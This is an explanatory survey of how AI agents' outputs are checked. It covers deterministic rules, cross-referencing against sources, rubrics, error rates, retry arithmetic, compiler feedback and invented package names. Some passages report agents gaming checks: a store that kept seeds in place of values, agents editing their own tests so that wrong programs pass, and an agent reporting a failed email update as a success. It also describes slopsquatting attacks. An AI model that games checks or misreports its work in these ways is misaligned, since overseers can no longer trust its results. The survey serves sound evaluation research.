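# Rule-based and cross-referencing verification of AI agent outputs

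## What it means to check an agent's answer

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a database. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, handle insurance claims and write research reports. Each time an agent finishes, someone or something has to decide whether to accept the result. A program can apply fixed rules to it, a grader can check it against a list of criteria, or a person can compare it with a trusted source or just read it.

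Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 widely used products that share four properties instead of choosing one definition. Each product works with little supervision, plans towards a complex goal, changes things through tools, and copes with loosely worded instructions. The tools matter most for checking because an agent, unlike a plain chatbot, may alter files and records as well as produce text, and what it reports about them may be false.

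In writing on agents, "verification" can mean anything from a model's criticism of its own answer to formal proof, as *VReAct* (2026) points out. The paper adopts a narrower sense from software engineering, which is testing whether one output of one run meets a stated condition. A pass applies only to that output, and the same agent may fail the same task on another run.

### What an agent leaves behind

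The simplest output is a text answer, such as a company's revenue for one quarter. If somebody already knows the figure, a program can compare the answer with a reference key, a stored set of answers treated as correct.

A patch is a proposed change to existing code. Checkers usually run it against a test suite, a set of programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with what its owners expect. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, a patch is accepted there only if the tests that failed before now pass and the other tests still pass.

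Cited reports are harder to check, because two good reports on the same question may have almost no sentences in common. DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of 100 research tasks, gives each report two scores, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One measures how the content compares with an expert's report, and the other measures whether the cited sources support the claims.

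Finally, an agent may change a record in a software system, such as a booking, a refund or an email setting. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which may end with "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. An end-state check is a program that inspects the files, records or settings an agent leaves behind. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, computes a short digital fingerprint of the final database and another of the database as it should look, and passes the agent if the two match. Some requirements don't show up in the database. All 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) have an end-state check, and 30 of them also have a written criterion for the agent's final message.

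### Four families of check

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build agents which methods give them confidence in the agents' output. Their questionnaire grouped the methods into four categories.

| Family | Methods on the questionnaire | What the verdict rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Grammar and syntax checks; domain rules that experts define | A rule that someone wrote beforehand |
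| Cross-referencing | External fact-checking; knowledge-graph validation; automated citation checks | A document or database outside the output |
| Model-based | Repeated answers compared for consistency; confidence estimates; critique models; hostile probing by models; comparison across models; language-model judges | A model's estimate |
| Human review | Expert review; manual citation checks; crowdsourced ratings; hostile probing by people | A person's judgement |

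A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things; Wikidata is the best-known public one. A language-model judge is a language model that grades another system's output.

The questionnaire does not list compilers and tests by name, but they belong with the rules. A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the grammar of the programming language. Compilers, type checkers, proof checkers and test suites are all deterministic checks, which means they apply fixed rules and give the same verdict on the same output under the same conditions. A test that depends on the clock or the network can pass at one time and fail at another because those conditions change. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that compilation and test suites give coding agents a fast signal that most other agents lack.

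A deterministic check finds only the defects its rules describe. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test using six sound files of evidence about computer networks and 24 altered copies, each with one of four types of visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot. All 24 copies passed the automatic format check because none of its rules covered these defects. Two language-model verifiers also accepted all 24. A small program written specifically for the four types of defect rejected every altered copy and accepted every sound file, but this result is less impressive than it sounds because the program's makers knew what to look for.

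Cross-referencing means comparing an output with something outside it, such as a document, a database, a knowledge graph or a cited source. It therefore covers reference keys and the expected database in an end-state check, even though a simple deterministic program does the comparing. The questionnaire labels this family "not model-based". That label fits a Wikidata lookup but fits citation checks less well, because either a person or a language model can read a paragraph and decide whether it supports a claim. When a person does it, the questionnaire classifies the comparison as human review. The four families are thus defined partly by what an output is checked against and partly by who does the checking, so a single tool can belong to several. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is building one such tool. In NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*,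 language-model judges follow a written rubric to compare each citation in a report with a collection of trusted documents.

### Where rubrics fit

A rubric is a list of criteria for one task or field, often with points attached. The grader is the person, program or language model that decides whether an output meets each criterion. Experts normally write the rubric before grading starts, and the grader applies the same wording to every output, so in that respect the rubric is a fixed rule.

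*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) contrasts a duty to keep logs for twenty-four months, which a few lines of code can check, with a requirement that "the disclosure is adequate", which code cannot settle. Many requirements combine the two. For example, a firm may have to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline from two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. Lawyers have long made this distinction between rules, whose content is settled before anyone acts, and standards, which get their content when someone judges the conduct.

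*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,464 yes-or-no criteria for 24 investment-banking tasks. About a fifth mainly require the grader to recompute a figure, and another 9% to match labels, such as the names of spreadsheet tabs, word for word. About 16% concern fonts, layout and visual style, and a further 5% concern whether required disclosures are present and whether the narrative fits the analysis. Even recomputing a figure is not entirely mechanical, because the grader first has to work out which files to open and where the inputs are.

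Rhodes tested whether language models can sort criteria into those that code can settle and those that need a judge. On clear cases, four models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). On clauses from the EU AI Act and from guidance for US brokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later still labelled 41% of the judgement clauses in the regulatory texts as checkable by code. The 41% figure should be treated with some caution because a language model produced the answer key. The disagreement between the models does not depend on that key.

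A rubric falls between the families because its text is as fixed as a compiler's rules, but many of its verdicts depend on the grader.

### One report, three checks

Suppose a school district asks an agent whether to replace a school's gas boilers with heat pumps. The agent returns a two-page report that recommends the switch. It attaches a script that calculates the payback period, which is the number of years until the savings cover the cost. The report cites a government table of electricity prices and a field study of heat-pump efficiency.

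Deterministic checks can test whether the script runs without an error, whether it returns eight years for a cost of 200,000 dollars and savings of 25,000 dollars a year, and what it does when the savings are zero. Another program could confirm that the payback period in the prose matches the script's output and that both links open. None of these checks would reveal that the agent had typed a ten-year-old electricity price into the script, which would make the answer wrong even though the arithmetic was right.

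An energy engineer might write four criteria for the rubric: the report gives a payback period, states its assumption about future gas prices, compares the purchase cost with the district's budget, and makes a recommendation that follows from the figures. A program could nearly determine whether the report gives a payback period, but it is harder to judge whether the recommendation follows. An eight-year payback is attractive for a building that will be used for another thirty years and poor for one that the district may close in five. A grader who knows about school buildings will consider this, but one who doesn't may simply mark the criterion as met. The old electricity price could go unnoticed here too, unless a criterion requires the grader to check it.

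Cross-referencing starts from the two citations. The checker looks for the report's figure in the price table and for its efficiency claim in the field study. Plain mismatches are easy to catch. *SEVA* (2026), which presents a model for checking claims against sources, gives the example of a claim about participants from 12 countries whose source mentions 8. Subtler faults take more than one question. NIST asks whether the source supports the claim, whether the text conveys the source's full message, and whether the source is strong enough for how heavily the claim relies on it. Suppose the field study reports the efficiency that the agent quotes, but measured it in mild weather and warned of a drop in the cold. The citation passes on support, but it fails on completeness if the agent left out the warning, and it probably also fails on strength for a school with hard winters.

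An output is grounded when an identified source supports each of its claims. The instructions for human raters in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) require the source to fully support all the information in the response. A response can meet this standard and still be false. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) separates grounding, which concerns a chosen collection of documents, from factuality, which concerns accepted knowledge about the world. If the government table is out of date and the agent copies it faithfully, the price is grounded but wrong. The recommendation that this school buy heat pumps has no source to compare it with. Cross-referencing can test the premises of that advice but does little to test the step from premises to advice.

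### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance occurs when a check passes a wrong output. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) reports a task in which a user back from leave wanted the automatic email reply switched off. The agent stored the word "False" as text where the system needed a logical value. Such software treats any non-empty text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. The update returned no error and the agent reported success, so anyone who checked only the agent's message would have accepted the work.

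A false rejection occurs when a check marks a correct output as wrong. Anthropic reports that on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, the expected answer to one question was 96.124991… and the grader rejected 96.12. One model's score rose from 42% to 95% after engineers fixed this and other faults in the benchmark and gave the model a less restrictive setup. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the rounding fix alone.

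The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a check accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Either rate alone can mislead, because a check that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 language models write checks for agent tasks. In the records they analysed, at least 87.9% of each model's false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution. One check rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of allowed operations left out a permitted read-only query.

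### What the studies take as the truth

Nobody can count false acceptances without knowing which outputs were wrong, and research on checking gets that knowledge in several ways.

In an experiment, researchers know whether each output is right or wrong from how they built it. Yin and colleagues labelled 4,993 test cases as right or wrong before running any check on them. Such labels need checking too. The team dropped 45 of its 267 initial tasks after confirming defects in the original benchmarks' checkers. Most of the defects were in a program that counted skipped tests as passes.

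An audit re-examines the verdicts of a check already in use. It treats the auditors' own findings as the correct answers, and auditors sometimes test the check by giving it a solution they know to be bad. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checkers of six benchmarks and found both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, with wrong acceptances more common. The way auditors choose cases limits the errors they can find. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), reviewers re-examined 150 failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, including one against an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. Because they reviewed only failures, this figure does not measure false acceptance.

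In human review, people who would have to work with an agent's output, such as the maintainers of a software project, judge it after an automated check has done so. Their decision serves as the ground truth, and it may depend on qualities the check wasn't built to measure, such as how readable the code is.

In an agreement study, experts grade the same outputs separately, and researchers measure how closely another grader matches them. In the study by Dücker and colleagues, the two bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, a kappa of 0.82. A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements and corrected other errors, and the resulting labels served as the ground truth. If a language-model judge is right where the experts are wrong, researchers using this design count its answer as a mistake.

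Field records include only errors that people later discover, as when a court finds that a cited case does not exist, so a count from the field is usually a minimum. Discovery can take a long time, and a team that automates insurance work told Pan and colleagues that it learns of errors through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. They relied on these self-reports and did not inspect the systems directly. Because they asked which methods give builders confidence, the answers measure builders' trust in a method but not its error rate.

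Theoretical work starts from definitions and assumptions rather than outputs, and works out what passing a check could establish if those held. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes three gaps: between what people want and what they write down, between the conditions they assume and those the system meets, and between the written requirements and what the check catches. For example, if the school district mainly wanted lower emissions but asked only about cost, the heat-pump report could pass every check above and still answer the wrong question.

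## Theory: what a passed check can establish

A program can pass every test and still disappoint its owner. *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, by Krentsel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, describes three gaps that can each cause this and defines them with five letters. The examples in the table concern a program that pays refunds for an online shop.

| Letter | Meaning | Example |
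|---|---|---|
| I, intent | What the people responsible want | Refund honest customers without losing money to fraud |
| R, requirements | What they wrote down | "Refund any order returned within 30 days" |
| W, real world | The conditions the program will meet | Customers in 40 countries |
| M, environment model | The conditions that the check assumes | Orders in euros and dollars |
| E, evaluator | The check that accepts or rejects the program | A suite of 200 tests |

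The requirement gap is the difference between R and I. A customer who sends back an empty box within 30 days gets a refund under the written rule, although nobody at the shop wants to pay it. The model gap is the difference between M and W. A program that treats every currency as having cents will fail on the Japanese yen, and no test in euros or dollars will reveal the error. The evaluation gap comes from the check alone. A program that rejects returns on the thirtieth day breaks R under conditions that M includes, but it passes if none of the 200 tests uses that day.

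If the proof checker works correctly, a formal proof can close the evaluation gap because it covers every case that M allows, whereas tests cover only a sample. But the proof takes R and M as given, so it can't show that either is right.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, proved that a short program correctly finds the remainder of a divided by d. The program doubles d until the result exceeds a, then works back down. Dijkstra noted that the proof relies on exact arithmetic for whole numbers up to 2a. If a = 200 and d = 3 on a machine whose numbers wrap around to 0 after 255, repeated doubling reaches 192, then 384, which the machine stores as 128, and then 0. Further doubling still gives 0, so the program runs forever. This doesn't make the proof invalid, because the machine doesn't meet its assumptions.

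### A database that stored no values

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had agents write key-value stores from scratch. A key-value store is a simple database that looks up a value, such as an address, by its key, such as a customer number. The researchers' software tested each version for correctness, measured its speed and gave the results to the agents, which revised the design.

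After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed on one benchmark jumped roughly sixfold, and the new version passed the correctness tests. A reviewer surprised by the gain read the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark calculated each value from the key and a small starting number, or seed. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on each read, so the result matched what the test had written. It was fast because everything fit in memory. In the paper's example specification, 250 million values of 100 bytes take up 25 GB against a memory limit of 8 GB, so an ordinary store has to keep fetching data from disk. The seeds would take up 4 GB.

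Krentsel and colleagues find both outer gaps here, because the requirements did not mention keeping arbitrary values and the benchmark's values were predictable when real ones are not. The first gap is debatable, since the example requirements that Liu and colleagues print already include a rule that a read returns the last value written. A program that does this only for predictable values doesn't meet that rule. On that reading, the model gap alone explains the failure. But if the assumed conditions allowed any 100-byte value and the tests happened to use predictable ones, the failure came from an evaluation gap instead.

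What we call this failure matters less than how to fix it. Adding "must store the values" to the requirements would have changed nothing if the tests still only read values back. Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the values on each run, so that a program can return the right bytes only by storing them.

More tests of the old kind would not have helped either. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) proves a general limit. An agent might write various programs that no available test can tell apart from a correct one. If only 80% of these programs, weighted by how likely the agent is to write them, are acceptable, then no finite number of those tests can raise confidence in a passing program above 80%.

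Other failures in the same project are easier to classify. One agent, given a memory budget of 8 GB, built a store that used all 8 GB while idle and crashed within 30 seconds of the start of the evaluation. This was a requirement gap, because the person who wrote the specification had assumed that any sensible design would leave some headroom. Another store was fast because the keys in a recorded trace were closely packed whole numbers, but it would have returned wrong data for most other kinds of key, which is a model gap. A third dropped new data in a situation that a code comment described as "extremely rare". The tests never reached that situation, which is an evaluation gap if the assumed conditions allow it to occur at all. These anecdotes come from one project, so we can't infer from them how often each kind of failure occurs.

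### Certifying the outer gaps

Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that either outer gap is closed. To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that R allows exactly the behaviour the people responsible would accept. Those people leave out much of what they want because it seems too obvious to mention, and they discover other requirements only when they see the program running. A manager may realise that large refunds need a person's approval only after an agent pays the first one above 1,000 dollars. Software that predicts people's judgements from their past decisions doesn't solve this, since it could match every past decision and still be wrong about a new kind of case.

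The argument about the model gap is closer to pure logic. A certificate would have to show that the model M omits nothing important, which reasoning within M cannot do. Adding detail to M produces a larger model, which may also omit something important. Engineers can also run the program in the real world, but some conditions, such as a large power failure, are too expensive or dangerous to try, and the world may change after the test.

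This seems right, but it rules out only certifying that nothing has been missed. Bridge builders can't certify that they have thought of every load either, and most bridges stand. How large the gaps are in practice is an empirical question, and the paper's evidence is mostly individual cases, though it cites two rates. On SWE-bench Verified, 7.8% of the patches counted as correct fail the developers' own tests, and in three of 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The paper attributes overly permissive benchmark tests to the evaluation gap, and the second rate covers one kind of exercise, so neither shows how common the outer gaps are in general. The paper also raises a more specific concern about agents' ability to search. An agent that revises a program many times against a fixed check is likely to find whatever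 the check mistakenly rewards, and it may lack the background knowledge that would lead an engineer to reject the shortcut.

Krentsel and colleagues exempt domains where people can state the requirements and conditions completely. Their example is an adder for 8-bit numbers, which must return x + y, starting again from 0 after 255. A computer can try all 65,536 pairs of inputs, and all three gaps close, but only for the sum. The circuit's speed and power use would need their own requirements and conditions.

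Mathematics is nearly as closed. When the task is only to check a formal proof, nothing outside the formal system matters, so the model gap practically disappears. The requirement gap can remain, because the formal statement may not match the written theorem. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a comparison between an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, and its version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In one place the Lean version needed a stronger assumption and so established a weaker result. The researchers concluded that the Lean code did not verify the proof as written, but not that the written proof was wrong. Still, this gap is usually far easier to inspect than the one in ordinary software, because a theorem's statement tends to be much shorter than its proof.

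Speeding up existing code is an intermediate case. The old program defines much of what the new one should do, including behavior that nobody wrote down. But it may contain bugs, and comparing the two programs tests only the inputs that someone tries.

### What tests can and cannot settle

Even when R and M are fixed, tests rarely close the evaluation gap. Dijkstra described a university computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and trying them all at tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treats the circuit as a sealed box can therefore test only a negligible share of these multiplications, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing to show the presence of bugs "but never to show their absence", and that a convincing argument must be based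 on how a program works inside.

The 8-bit adder is an exception. Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that exhaustive testing proves correctness when the set of inputs is finite, and is practical when that set is also small. Large samples can also reveal very rare faults. In one of the key-value stores, the tests caught an error that occurred once in 225 million reads. A suite with a tenth as many reads would probably have missed it.

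A test also needs an expected result. Software engineers call the source of that result an oracle, and the test oracle problem is that a reliable one may not exist. In a 1982 paper on "non-testable" programs, Elaine Weyuker pointed out that people often write a program because they don't know the answer.

An agent that writes its own tests can pass them with an incorrect program. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines agents that wrote programs for finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures respond to loads. In one task, the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading in both the program and the expected results, so the two agreed. In 30 cases (12.0% of the total), agents responded to a mismatch by changing the test or reinterpreting its result, without changing the program. Other agents relied on general properties,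 such as matrix symmetry, that an incorrect program can also satisfy.

Expected results written by people can also be faulty. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used an extended test suite for MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. On 28 tasks, every solution that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because a comparison function in the extended suite mishandled very large numbers. The researchers dropped those tasks.

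Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what automatic checking can do. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. For example, a checker that could always tell whether a program calculates refunds correctly could also tell whether any program Q finishes. One could give the checker a new program that runs Q, ignores the result, and then calculates refunds correctly. The new program is correct only if Q finishes, so the checker's verdict would reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every Q.

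The theorem rules out only an automatic check of behaviour that gives the correct answer for every program. It allows a correct verdict on a particular program, and a computer can still check a proof that someone supplies. It also allows a checker that never accepts a wrong program, as long as it rejects some right ones or sometimes gives no answer. Many type checkers work this way, rejecting some harmless programs to exclude a certain kind of error. Designers can also restrict the programming language or the inputs until the question becomes decidable.

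### How much a pass is worth

Most checks make mistakes, so it helps to know what share of the answers that pass are right. This share depends on the check's false acceptance rate, α, its false rejection rate, β, and the share of all checked answers that are right, p.

Take 1,000 answers, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. If p = 0.6, there are 600 right answers, of which 540 pass, and 400 wrong ones, of which 80 pass. Of the 620 passes, 80, or 12.9%, are wrong. If p = 0.05, only 45 right answers pass, along with 190 wrong ones, and 81% of the passes are wrong. In general, the share of passes that are right is

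$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}$$

The same formula is easier to use with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1−β)/α, which is 4.5 in this example. Odds of 3 to 2 become 6.75 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become about 1 to 4. When right answers are rare, false acceptance matters far more than false rejection. At p = 0.05, cutting β to zero would still leave 79% of passes wrong. Bringing that share back to 12.9% with β unchanged would require cutting α from 20% to about 0.7%.

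Something similar may be happening in *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to their own earlier work in stages. After an agent failed one stage, the next was harder to get right because it built on faulty code. Agents still passed their own tests at the end of 713 stages that followed a failure, but only 24.5% of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Either weak tests or a low p could produce this figure, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

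α depends on the model that wrote the answers as well as on the check, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the check. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found on three sets of programming tasks that α rises with the ability of the model that writes the code. A plausible reason is that stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the tests miss a larger share of the mistakes they do make. A false acceptance rate measured on one model's output may therefore be too low for a better model.

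### Retrying until something passes

When a check rejects an answer, the obvious response is to have the agent try again. Suppose that it keeps trying the same task until an answer passes, and that the attempts are independent. Each attempt produces a right answer that passes with probability a = p(1−β), where p is now the chance of a right answer on this task. It produces a pass of either kind with probability s = a + (1−p)α. Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N attempts is

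$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that anything passes, and it grows with N. The first part, a/s, is the share of passes that are right, and it doesn't depend on N. With p = 0.05 and the error rates above, allowing ten attempts instead of one raises the chance of a pass from 23.5% to 93%, but 81% of the passes are still wrong. Right and wrong answers therefore increase by the same factor.

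Across many tasks, the share of accepted answers that are right falls with repeated attempts, because the easy tasks pass early and later attempts go to the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on a set of short Python tasks called HumanEval. They estimated that the model had an 87% chance of a right answer on the easy tasks, which made up about 58% of the set, and a 13% chance on the rest. The tests accepted every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, those values give the following results.

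| Attempt | Tasks without a pass so far | Share of them that are hard | New passes | Share of new passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 42% | 669 | 16% |
| 2 | 331 | 83% | 146 | 42% |
| 3 | 184 | 97% | 67 | 58% |

The third attempt adds 28 right answers and 39 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, stopping after two attempts is better. With unlimited attempts, every task eventually gets an answer that passes the check, and 284 of the 1,000 accepted answers are wrong.

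Stroebl and colleagues also tested this on real output. They collected at least 200 solutions per task from most of their models, used HumanEval's original tests as the check, and counted a solution as right only if it also passed a much larger set of tests. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also cut off their decimals, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. The share of passing solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

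These models are now old, and newer ones would solve most HumanEval tasks on the first try. The arithmetic still applies wherever tasks are hard for the current model and the check sometimes accepts wrong answers. The larger test suite covers the same written tasks, so the experiment measures only the evaluation gap, and errors from the outer gaps are additional. Developers also train models on answers that pass, which puts wrongly accepted answers into the training data.

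*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if a check makes random mistakes, the majority verdict of many independent runs on the same answer is more reliable than one run. Repetition can't correct a mistake that the check makes every time, and a deterministic check repeats all its mistakes as long as the conditions stay the same. Rerunning an unreliable test until it passes makes it more likely that a faulty patch will be accepted. A faulty patch that passes one run in ten by luck has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that teams who do this without recording the attempts fill their accepted code with patches that passed by luck.

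The formula also assumes that an agent learns nothing between attempts, but most coding agents read the error messages and revise their work. Revising can raise p, but it can also raise α, because the agent is adjusting its answer to the check. The key-value store came from about a dozen rounds of such feedback, and independent attempts might never have produced it.

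## Experiments with compilers, type checkers and static analysis

The first error messages that a coding agent works from usually come from tools that read its code without running it. Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the median of a list, which is the middle value in order of size, or the average of the two middle values when the list has an even length. It writes this in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare what type of value a variable holds:

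```
function median(values: number[]): number {
  const sorted = [...values].sort((a, b) => a - b);
  return sorted[Math.floor(sorted.length / 2)];
}
```

The function returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 10, although the median is 2.5. It passes every stage in the table, while three other faulty versions each fail at one stage.

| Stage | What it reads | What it rejects | Faulty median it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
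| Parser | The program's text | Text that breaks the language's grammar | The last line lacks a closing bracket |
| Dependency resolver | Names and versions of outside packages | Names missing from the registry, and versions that conflict | The function imports a package that does not exist |
| Type checker | The parsed program and its declared types | Values of the wrong type | The function returns the text "3.0" instead of a number |
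| Static analyser | The parsed program and a list of rules | Patterns that someone has listed as risky or careless | None |

A package is a bundle of code published for others to use, and a registry is a public store of packages, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Compilers often combine several stages. For example, the TypeScript compiler parses a program, checks its types and translates it into JavaScript. The C compiler gcc also reports calls to undefined functions.

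No stage compares the code with the definition of a median, so a function that returned the largest value would pass too. Catching the fault requires a test with an even-length list. The type checker also misses a type error. For an empty list the function returns `undefined`, which is not a number, but by default TypeScript treats every list position the program reads as holding a value.

Agents also produce structured data, such as a request to a refund system. A parser can confirm that the request is valid JSON, a common text format for data, and a validator can check it against a schema, which lists the required fields, types and permitted values. The validator rejects a refund of "fifty" if the amount must be a number. It accepts a refund of 500 dollars that should have been 50, unless the schema sets a maximum below 500 dollars.

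### Syntax errors and type errors

Some model providers enforce a schema while the model is writing, so the output can't break it. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) did the same with TypeScript's type rules in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens. After each token, their software works out whether the unfinished program can still become one that passes the type checker. If it can't, the software discards the token and the model picks another.

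In one of the paper's examples, the partial program ends in `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects text, but `num` is a number. The grammar allows the model to continue with `, 10)`, as CodeLlama 34B did, but the result doesn't compile. The type rules exclude that continuation and allow `.toString()`, which turns the number into text.

The researchers tested six open models on TypeScript versions of 159 HumanEval tasks and 384 MBPP tasks. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. When the models wrote new code or translated it from Python, the type rules cut compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Most of the remaining errors came from models that got stuck in a loop after a correction and never finished the program.

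The gain in working code was much smaller. The share of programs that passed the tests rose by 3.5% in relative terms for new code, and by 37% for repairs of programs that didn't compile, where there was more to gain. New code improved less because most failing programs already compiled. For example, of the 636 programs Gemma 2 27B wrote for HumanEval, only 15 failed to compile, and the type rules reduced that to 2. Its pass rate went from 69.5% to 71.2%, so about 28% of its programs compiled and still failed the tests. The types in those programs were correct, but compiling was weak evidence that a program did what the task asked.

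The models are now old. The split between syntax and type errors depends on the language. In *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), missing imports made up 56.6% of compilation errors in C++ and 35.5% in C. In Rust, 16.7% of errors concerned rules, absent from most languages, about which part of a program controls a piece of memory.

### Trying again with the compiler's messages

Most agents see compiler errors only after they have written the program. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) had 16 models write C programs for 699 tasks. If gcc rejected a program, the model received the error message and tried again, up to five attempts in all. The share of programs that compiled rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. For Llama 3.3, the largest model, it rose from 92.0% to 99.9%.

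On the tasks that gained most, calls to undefined functions fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75%, but programs in the wrong language fell by only 44%. An error message that identifies a missing bracket and its line makes the necessary change clear. If the model has written Python instead of C, gcc's errors about C grammar don't identify the real problem.

The team also judged by hand what the programs did on three of the tasks, covering 48 programs written with feedback and 48 without. Feedback cut the number of incorrect programs from 26 to 14, but the number of correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. The remaining programs attempted the task but left out something crucial. Three tasks are too few to measure the effect well, though one would expect a small effect because the process stopped as soon as a program compiled.

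*PROBE* (2026) found that compiler messages help more than a worked example in the prompt, particularly in strict languages such as Rust, but even the model that gained most solved only 7 percentage points more tasks. In *Toward Non-Expert Customized Congestion Control* (2026), models wrote programs that control how fast a computer sends data. After two rounds of feedback, all the programs compiled and passed the safety check for code that runs inside the operating system. Some still failed checks of how well they controlled traffic, where the feedback was less specific.

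Feedback matters more when the model is weak in the programming language. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026), GPT-5 wrote ABAP, the language of SAP's business software, and succeeded on 19% of attempts without feedback, 53% after two rounds and 77% after five. An early check can also stop an agent from building on a broken file. The coding agent SWE-agent undoes any edit that introduces a syntax error or an undefined name. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, undoing these edits raised the share of real bug reports it resolved from 15% to 18%.

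### Packages that do not exist

Language models sometimes import packages that do not exist. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* classes this as a false assumption about the environment, so it belongs to the model gap. In the largest early study, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. Of the packages named, 5.2% did not exist for commercial models and 21.7% did not exist for open models. The models invented 205,474 package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist at the time, and the one open model was no longer an outlier.

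These models answered single questions without tools. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can choose another, so its finished code probably contains fewer invented names. But the error disappears once somebody registers the name, which anyone with an email address can do. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads. An attacker can therefore collect names that models tend to invent and publish malware under them, which is known as slopsquatting. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several providers.

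The attack is possible but seems rare so far. About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 invented names had owners. Churilov did not inspect most of these packages, and some owners may have been researchers protecting the names. At least one owner had uploaded malware. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Finding a name in a registry shows that a package exists, but not that it is safe or that it is the one the agent meant. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) looks each name up on PyPI, then estimates from the name and the registry's record whether the package is suspicious. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so the lookup alone would have accepted them. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes generating only names from a fixed list, which prevents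 invented names but not the choice of a wrong package from the list.

A lookup can also reject correct code. Python programmers install the image library OpenCV as `opencv-python` but import it as `cv2`, so a checker that searches the registry for `cv2` is using the wrong name. Churilov's earlier versions had this error for many packages. Correcting it, along with some smaller errors, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

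### Working code that an attacker can break

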